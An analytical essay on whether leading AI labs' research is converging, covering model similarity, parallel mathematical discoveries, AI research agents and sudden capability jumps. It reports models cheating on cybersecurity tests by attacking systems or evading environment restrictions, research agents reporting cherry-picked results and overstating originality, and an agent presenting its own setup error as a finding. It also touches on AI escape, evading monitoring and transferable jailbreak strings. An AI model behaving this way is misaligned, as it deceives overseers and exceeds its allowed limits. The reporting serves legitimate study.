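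Later training could also have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues describe research by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's answers to a single task vary little, and that training on human ratings makes them vary even less. The models will become less alike if each company's training narrows its model's answers in a different direction, but more alike if all the companies reward the same qualities or train on one another's outputs. Developers could test which happens by measuring CAPA between their models before and after reinforcement learning.

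### How often models cheat

Britain's AI Security Institute has also compared how often models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's set limits to reach its goal by a shortcut. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with the same number of runs for each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

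GPT-5.5's rate was slightly closer to Claude Opus 4.7's than to GPT-5.4's, so these models' rates don't group neatly by company. But gaps of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance with this number of runs.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not only by capability. This fits Sutskever's view that later training can make models differ, although it hadn't made these models' cheating rates differ by much.

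Models that cheat at similar rates can still cheat in different ways. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. When AISI later asked about the cheating, both groups of models described it as wrong less than half the time.

Differences in how often the labs' models cheat are weak evidence that the labs' research is varied. A lab can change how often a model cheats by changing what it rewards, without changing the architecture or general training method. If transformers reached a limit, models that cheat often and models that rarely cheat would probably reach it together.

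### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science that dates from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some combination of values meets every condition. Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

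Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the exponent cn with one that grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is. The result matters only for theory. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still checks every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

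According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its paper within about a day and described the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

The ten days between Anthropic's discovery and OpenAI's announcement would not be surprising even if the labs' methods had nothing in common. If both labs' models became able to solve the problem at the same time, and each was certain to solve it on a random day in the following month, there would be a 56% chance of the two solutions coming within ten days of each other. Equal capability and determined effort are therefore enough to explain the timing, but they don't explain why two labs reached that capability in the same month after mathematicians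 had spent 27 years on the problem. Either similar budgets or similar research could explain that.

The content of the proofs is better evidence than the dates. Both algorithms count all the solutions to a puzzle, which is harder than deciding whether one exists and wasn't necessary to refute the hypothesis. That suggests a related approach, though any good method may lead naturally to counting. The two models had also learned from much of the same mathematics. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, and an OpenAI model could have learned the same techniques from them.

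### A second coincidence and a disputed one

On 23 November, both labs again released proofs of the same result, that VP and VNP are different. This means roughly that some formulas are easy to write down but need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to calculate. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, puts the gap between the releases at about four hours. OpenAI's paper came with a computer-checked proof, so its model had probably solved the problem before Anthropic published. A lab that learns a rival has published first has good reason to release its own result immediately, so the four-hour gap is weak evidence of when either model found its proof.

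In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says the two proofs' techniques looked similar on a first reading. Both use a difficult compression step and end with diagonalisation, a standard way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Diagonalisation is so common that its use in both proofs is only weak evidence of similarity, but the shared compression step is stronger evidence. However, 张 reports that the proofs differ at some key steps, and Anthropic's gives a stronger lower limit on the amount of calculation.

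Labs can also work on the same problem because they hear about each other's progress. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started the project a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. The company then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to the problem.

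The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working towards the same result with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. But OpenAI's proof built on an approach developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two teams familiar with that approach could have arrived at similar proofs without any leak.

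Coincidences like these attract attention, which can make them seem more common than they are. Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, and OpenAI made no matching announcement. But a lab close to a proof may stop when a rival publishes first, so labs may have worked in parallel even on results that only one of them announced. A list of the problems each lab tried and failed to solve would be more informative. If the labs failed on the same problems for the same reasons, their models probably have the same weaknesses.

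### Why different research can produce similar outputs

Two labs could follow different research strategies and still release models with identical strengths and weaknesses, because a released model contains only the ideas that worked. One lab might have spent a third of its research budget on alternatives to the transformer while another spent nothing on them, but if the alternatives failed, both would release transformers.

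Models with different designs can get similar scores, as Moonshot's full-attention model and its Gated DeltaNet hybrid did on most tests. Distillation can also make models alike even when the research behind them differs.

Researchers could find out how much architecture affects a model's mistakes by comparing models that have different architectures but learned from nearly the same data. Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid are good candidates because anyone can download them. The researchers would also need a second transformer trained separately on Olmo 3's data, to see how much the mistakes of two models with the same design differ. If Olmo Hybrid's mistakes were as close to Olmo 3's as the second transformer's were, the data would probably be the main source of similarity. A new architecture trained on the usual text would then add less variety than people might expect from its design.

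## Whether AI research agents widen or narrow the search

The leading labs now use their own models to help build the next ones. If those models tend to suggest the same ideas, labs could end up with the same research plans without copying one another. But agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor) make experiments cheaper, so labs may be able to test ideas that they would once have ignored.

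### How much research the labs delegate

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, doing most of each task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

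Agents mostly carry out ideas that people have chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. A model's tendency to favor certain ideas can't narrow a lab's plans much while people make them. This may be changing, though. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's programming agent, helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

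### What cheaper experiments make possible

Suppose testing an idea costs $150,000 in researchers' time and $50,000 in compute, and success would be worth $20 million. The test is worth running if the idea has more than a 1% chance of working. If agents cut the labour cost to $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.3%, and many stranger ideas become worth testing. Even if labour were free, the $50,000 compute cost would keep the threshold at 0.25%. Agents therefore help least with radically different designs, which need the most compute for a fair test.

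OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown. The count doesn't measure how varied the experiments were, since a thousand small variations on one training method would raise it as much as a thousand different methods.

The agents' uneven skills may favour familiar designs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives their success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A lab with an unfamiliar architecture would have to write much more of that code than a lab with an ordinary transformer, where most of it already exists.

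There is also some evidence that AI research agents could widen the search. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that wrote code for an operation used in AlphaFold, and the code ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. If agents can do this for other unusual operations, they could reduce the transformer's head start in fast software. The engineers who set the task, however, said the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

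### Thousands of proposals, few different ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 per topic were left. New ideas became rarer as the list grew, so another 4,000 would have added few. Yet expert reviewers rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. These results can both be true because a reviewer who sees one proposal can't tell how often the model has repeated it.

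The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, and collected only 49 human ideas, too few to show how often people would repeat one another. Some of the apparent novelty may also be false. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier versions of the methods proposed in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

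Running more copies of a model doesn't produce ideas that the model can't come up with. Suppose a model can find half of the good ideas in a field. A million copies will still find only half. Three such models with independent blind spots would find 87.5% between them, but three with the same blind spots would still find only half. Models from different labs often make the same mistakes, so the labs' agents may well be closer to the second case.

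Research agents can also converge while they work. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* describes an experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The best agent-designed method closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, while the best human-tuned method closed 23%. But agents left to choose their own direction tended to settle on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers.

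The experiment measured variety with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the work devoted to each method. The quantity 2^H can be read as the effective number of methods in use. If nine agents try nine different methods, the effective number is 9. If seven use the same method and the other two each use one of their own, it is about 2, even though the group uses three methods.

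When the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, the agents' methods stayed varied, spanning 11 families. So at least some of the narrowing came from the researchers' setup, and a sentence or two of instructions was enough to reduce it.

### How agents treat unfamiliar methods

A varied list of ideas is useful only if someone tests the unusual ones properly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat.

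After Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from earlier methods it already had access to. When the models got stuck, both reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, which used compute that could have gone to a different idea. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were.

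SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. This is worrying for neglected approaches, because an agent should find it easier to persist with a method that people have already shown to work than with one nobody has tried. If every lab's agents give up this quickly, they could all reject the same good idea without communicating. But Epoch has tested only one invention so far, and Fable 5.1's failure to make a known method work suggests that low scores may reflect poor execution as much as a lack of ideas.

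Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If an agent made the same error when testing a new architecture, it could record the architecture as a dead end because of a mistake in the set-up.

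*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A lab that used such models to choose among proposals might therefore lose unusual ideas even if its people still suggested them.

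*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a similar conclusion by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A post on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists creativity and judgement among what the agents lacked.

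### Easy measurement and the choice of topics

AI could also narrow research by changing which questions people ask. The best-known evidence comes from a study of 41.3 million natural science papers by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists who built on those papers engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data.

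The 4.63% reduction is small, and scientists in data-rich areas may be more likely to use AI. In most of the papers, people still chose the questions and used AI to analyse data. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about research agents, though something similar could happen in AI labs. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. If agents make it easy to improve a benchmark score but not to work out what a new kind of memory should do, labs have another reason to work on the benchmark.

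### The Jacobian counterexample

The strongest evidence that AI can search where people haven't comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

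In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credited Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The counterexample is a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes.

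Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao, a mathematician, explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that roughly 1,300 terms have to cancel for it to work. That is far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians have since found a simpler way to see why it works. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which of its factors is chosen as the linear one. Multiplication can therefore send three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. Nearby pairs still give different cubics, because a tiny change to the factors doesn't make them swap roles. The counterexample is this multiplication restricted to a three-dimensional slice of the pairs.

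A language model helped to find something that mathematicians had missed for 87 years, and the discovery took more than a large number of guesses. This counts against the view that models can only repeat familiar ideas. But a person chose the question, and a correct answer could be checked at once, which made strange ideas unusually easy to test. A strange architecture may look bad for months before it looks good, and Epoch's tests suggest that agents give up long before that.

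### Methods that AI found and labs adopted

AI-found improvements to AI itself are mostly less dramatic. In 2017, Google researchers used an automated search, guided by a neural network, to find better activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies to its numbers between layers. The search found a function they named Swish, which two human researchers had already proposed in 2016. The search still helped bring the function into wide use, and a variant is now in most leading open language models, but it became one more component that nearly all labs share.

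A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible allows a rough comparison between people and AI. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the contest's records list AI systems as having helped with four recent improvements. The paper's examples of deeper contributions come from people. One is Muon, a new way of calculating updates to a model's parameters, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2.

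The pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra may be more important than any of these, but OpenAI hasn't said what they were. No lab has announced that an AI agent invented a replacement for the transformer or pre-training.

### Keeping the agents' approaches different

Sutskever told Patel that extra copies of one researcher, even a very good one, would soon add little, because a research team needs people who think differently from one another. Developers can make a model's answers more random, but Patel pointed out that this tends to produce gibberish. Scientists differ more usefully because each has opinions about what is likely to work.

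Sutskever suggested competition. If several agents work on the same problem and can see what the others are trying, each has a reason to try something else. The firms in the worked example based on Dasgupta and Maskin's model also spread out, but they spread out enough only when they earned nothing from a shared success. Markets rarely reward firms this way, but a lab could choose to credit each of its agents only with what the group would have missed without that agent. If two agents found the same 5-point improvement and a third found a separate 2-point one, only the third would get credit.

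Such a reward would work only if the lab could tell a new method from an old one under a new name. Epoch's agents overstated their originality even without a reward for it, and agents rewarded for being different would have even more reason to do so. Letting agents see one another's results is also risky, because agents rewarded only for success could copy whichever one is ahead.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a 2023 system in which a language model wrote and improved short programs, dealt with this by separating its programs into groups called islands. New programs built only on others from the same island. Every few hours, the system deleted the programs on the weaker half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving one. Zollman's simulations support a similar arrangement for scientists, since a period of isolation gives approaches that start slowly time to improve,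 while the restarts stop poor ones from lasting forever.

Separate islands can't produce ideas that the underlying model would never generate, so labs also need sources of ideas outside it. Rivals' models may help a little, and people with unusual training probably help more. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent in OpenAI's survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that made that trade might run more experiments, but it would have fewer people to suggest ideas the agents hadn't generated.

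## How a neglected method could produce a sudden advance

Byrnes's forecast, in which a small team overtakes everyone else, is an extreme version of a more general argument that needs neither brain-like AI nor superintelligence. The general argument has four steps:

1. A method exists that is much better than today's.
2. The leading labs aren't testing it.
3. Once it works, its finder can scale it up quickly on computers that already exist.
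4. The finder gains a large lead before others copy it.

If each step had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 6% chance of holding. Those odds are invented, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

### How many months a jump is worth

Labs make progress by finding better methods and by using more compute, and the two effects multiply. Suppose that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a*, and training compute grows by a factor of *c*. A sudden gain by a factor of *G* then equals 12 × ln *G* / ln(*ac*) months of ordinary progress.

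*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate for *a* of sixfold a year. It used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, then compared their positions with their training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 30-fold gain is worth about 13 months of progress and a 1,000-fold gain about 26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, which shortens the jumps to 12 and 24 months.

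Compute may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and expects them to reach a limit around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Without longer runs, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the jumps would equal 13 and 27 months of growth.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, including later training and better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a level some model has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, though this is a slightly different quantity. The table assumes compute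 grows fivefold.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Value of a 30-fold gain | Value of a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 21 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 15 months |

Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a check that doesn't need a figure for compute growth. Multiplying a model's compute by *F* adds about 0.168 × ln *F* to its score. A 30-fold gain therefore adds 0.57, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and a 1,000-fold gain adds 1.16, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models improved by 0.55 a year, so these gains equal 12 and 25 months of progress. Estimates from three families of Llama models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and 0.168 is their average. Across that range, the smaller gain equals 9 to 15 months and the larger one 18 to 30.

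### When the arithmetic misleads

A compute-equivalent gain makes sense only if the old method could eventually match the new one with more compute. If a new method adds an ability that no amount of compute would give the old one, its gain on tasks that need the ability is infinite. The practical value of such abilities varies widely. Mamba-3 gained the ability to tell odd counts from even ones, but only narrowly beat its rivals on ordinary tests. A model that kept learning after its release might be worth far more, because most jobs require people to learn as they go.

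Reasoning models show the problem on a larger scale. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4o to o3 equals about 80 times the compute. But a GPT-4o trained with 80 times the compute would probably have known more facts and still answered without reasoning first.

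The gain from a method can also depend on how much compute is used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If the field finds such a method early, the gain grows gradually with compute, but if the field neglects it until training runs are very large, the whole gain can arrive at once.

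### Whether large gains remain to be found

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes the growth in model capabilities in recent years mainly to algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

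This could mean that many gains remain undiscovered. Labs are improving their methods sixfold a year, which compounds to a 30-fold gain every 23 months, and the gains show no sign of running out. Labs will probably have built a method 30 times better than today's by the end of 2028, so such a method almost certainly exists.

But the same pace also makes it harder for an outsider to catch up. Suppose a neglected method could be 1,000 times as efficient as today's transformers but would take four years to develop. If the labs' own methods improved sixfold a year, they would be about 1,300 times as efficient as today's by then, and the neglected method would arrive slightly behind. Such a method can produce a jump only if it matures quickly or the labs' progress slows.

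Rapid algorithmic progress is weak evidence of how well labs search for new architectures if most of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 training operations, the gain was 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold, or about 24% a year, from better model designs. Larger models might have gained more from the newer designs.

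Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that the labs search effectively among methods similar to their own, but weak evidence about very different ones, since the labs could make the same progress without looking at any of those.

### How the labs could miss it

Labs are less likely to overlook a gain if it is large and obvious. A method that was 1,000 times better at every size would stand out in experiments costing a few hundred dollars, which thousands of groups can afford. Labs could much more easily miss a method that overtakes the transformer only above 10^22 operations, but a small team would also struggle to pay for the runs needed to discover its advantage. The argument is strongest for methods between these extremes, or for those that need something the labs don't have, such as unusual chips, data from a robot's own actions or several years of patient development.

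Labs can neglect even familiar research. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pre-training, although they came out almost three years apart.

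*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the simple explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research to a large amount of spare compute. If that is right, gains can pile up in a neglected area and arrive together, even at a rich lab that knows the area well.

Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's capability scores did not improve correspondingly faster, so a large jump in one part of training can evidently produce a much smaller one in what the finished models can do. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement.

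### Scaling up and staying ahead

The computers needed for a rapid scale-up exist, and the top labs don't control most of them. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside those labs, though their share is growing. A team with a convincing result could probably raise the money to scale up. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost $174 million, and AMI and Ineffable have each raised over $1 billion.

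Scaling up would be harder because the team would need fast software and good settings for an unfamiliar design, which might run badly on existing chips. Investors and cloud providers would also want to see results before committing hundreds of millions of dollars, so more people would learn that the method worked.

How long the lab that discovers the method stays ahead depends on how quickly rivals copy it, and hardly at all on the size of the gain. If rivals took 130 days, as DeepSeek did after o1-preview, a lab with a 30-fold gain would be a year ahead of them for about four months.

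OpenAI's first reasoning models came close to this. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini scored 2.16 in September 2024, while the best earlier model among their published examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.81. The best models had been improving by about 0.35 a year until that spring, so the gain equalled roughly a year of progress at the old rate. The jump looks smaller over a longer period, because Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

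Getting the full benefit of an idea can take longer than copying it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could be the same shift to reasoning, a year after OpenAI's. Anthropic then caught up, so the delay didn't give OpenAI a permanent advantage.

A lab that found such a method could keep its lead for longer if the better AI sped up the lab's own research. Davidson describes a common model in which progress becomes self-accelerating if algorithmic efficiency grows faster than research effort. He argues that methods whose gains depend on scale make this somewhat less likely, because a lab's compute would barely grow during a few months of very fast research. He expects the effect to be small, but no lab has published the data needed to check this.

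### The transformer as a test case

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on translation. In that paper, the smaller of their two main models already beat every earlier system at translating English into German, with about a sixth of the training compute used for the best earlier single model.

Even so, the field didn't switch at once. In February 2018 the Allen Institute released ELMo, an influential language model built from LSTMs. That spring another Google team gave a recurrent translation model some of the transformer's training techniques, and the recurrent model beat the transformer. At the model sizes people were using, it was reasonable to think the techniques mattered more than the architecture.

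| Date | Months after the paper | Model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 12 | OpenAI's first GPT, with 117 million parameters |
| October 2018 | 16 | Google's BERT, with 340 million |
| July 2019 | 25 | Facebook's RoBERTa, with 355 million |
| February 2020 | 32 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion |
| May 2020 | 35 | OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion |

GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as much compute as the larger 2017 translation model. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew during that scale-up, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352-fold by 2023. For the years around 2017, they cite two earlier estimates, 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. A 60-fold gain equaled about 21 months of progress at the average pace between 2012 and 2023. By that measure the transformer was a sudden advance, but the field took about three years to adopt it widely and scale it up, so nobody saw a jump in 2017.

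The transformer fits only part of the four-step argument. It was much better than existing methods, but it came from one of the richest labs in the world, which then published it. OpenAI used it to build the most capable models, so the lab that invented it didn't keep its lead. Scaling was slow because companies still had to be persuaded to spend millions of dollars on a single model, and then tens of millions.

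Two of these conditions have changed. A lab that found an equally good method today could train a very large model within months, and would probably keep the details secret. A 352-fold gain would equal about 21 months of progress at the current pace, and this time most of it could arrive with the first large model. The history gives less support to the idea that an unknown team would make the discovery. Google and several of its rivals were already looking for alternatives to recurrent networks.

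### Whether similar AI systems are safer

Safety research is easier when labs build similar systems. Someone who learns how to find a hidden goal inside one transformer can try the same technique on every other lab's models. Many current safety checks rely on reading a model's written chain of thought and would be useless on a system that didn't reason in words. If four labs used four unrelated designs, safety researchers would have to divide their time among them.

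Variety among labs' designs makes a breakthrough more likely, but it can raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, depending on how many systems must fail to cause one. Suppose four labs each use a design with a 10% chance of a disastrous flaw. If one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 10% when the labs share a design and 34% when their designs are independent. If every system must fail, for instance because a sound system could catch the flawed ones, the risk is still 10% with a shared design but only 0.01% with independent ones.

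An AI that could escape control and do enormous damage by itself belongs to the first case. Everyday oversight is closer to the second, because labs increasingly use one model to check another's work, and models tend to overlook mistakes they would make themselves. Similarity between models also helps attackers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT but far less often on Claude, perhaps because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

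Safety researchers would have less time to prepare for a jump from outside the current paradigm. If a 30-fold gain arrived at once, they would lose about a year they could have spent studying the systems in between. A small company with few safety staff might discover the method, and its rivals would rush to copy it.

Some proposed safeguards would also miss such a system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree on limits based on pre-training loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A superlearner of the kind David Silver wants to build would have no pre-training, so it could become very capable without reaching a limit. Anthropic's counterproposal, which Radar Digital describes, would apply to any design. It would test what finished models can do, whether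 they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does.

Rules based on compute have a similar weakness. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because frontier models need less compute than people thought. A reply points out that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more. A neglected method could make the problem much worse. If it made training 1,000 times more efficient, a developer could match a 10^26-operation training run with 10^23 operations, which would cost about $174,000 at the prices assumed earlier, and regulators would have little chance of noticing a purchase that small.
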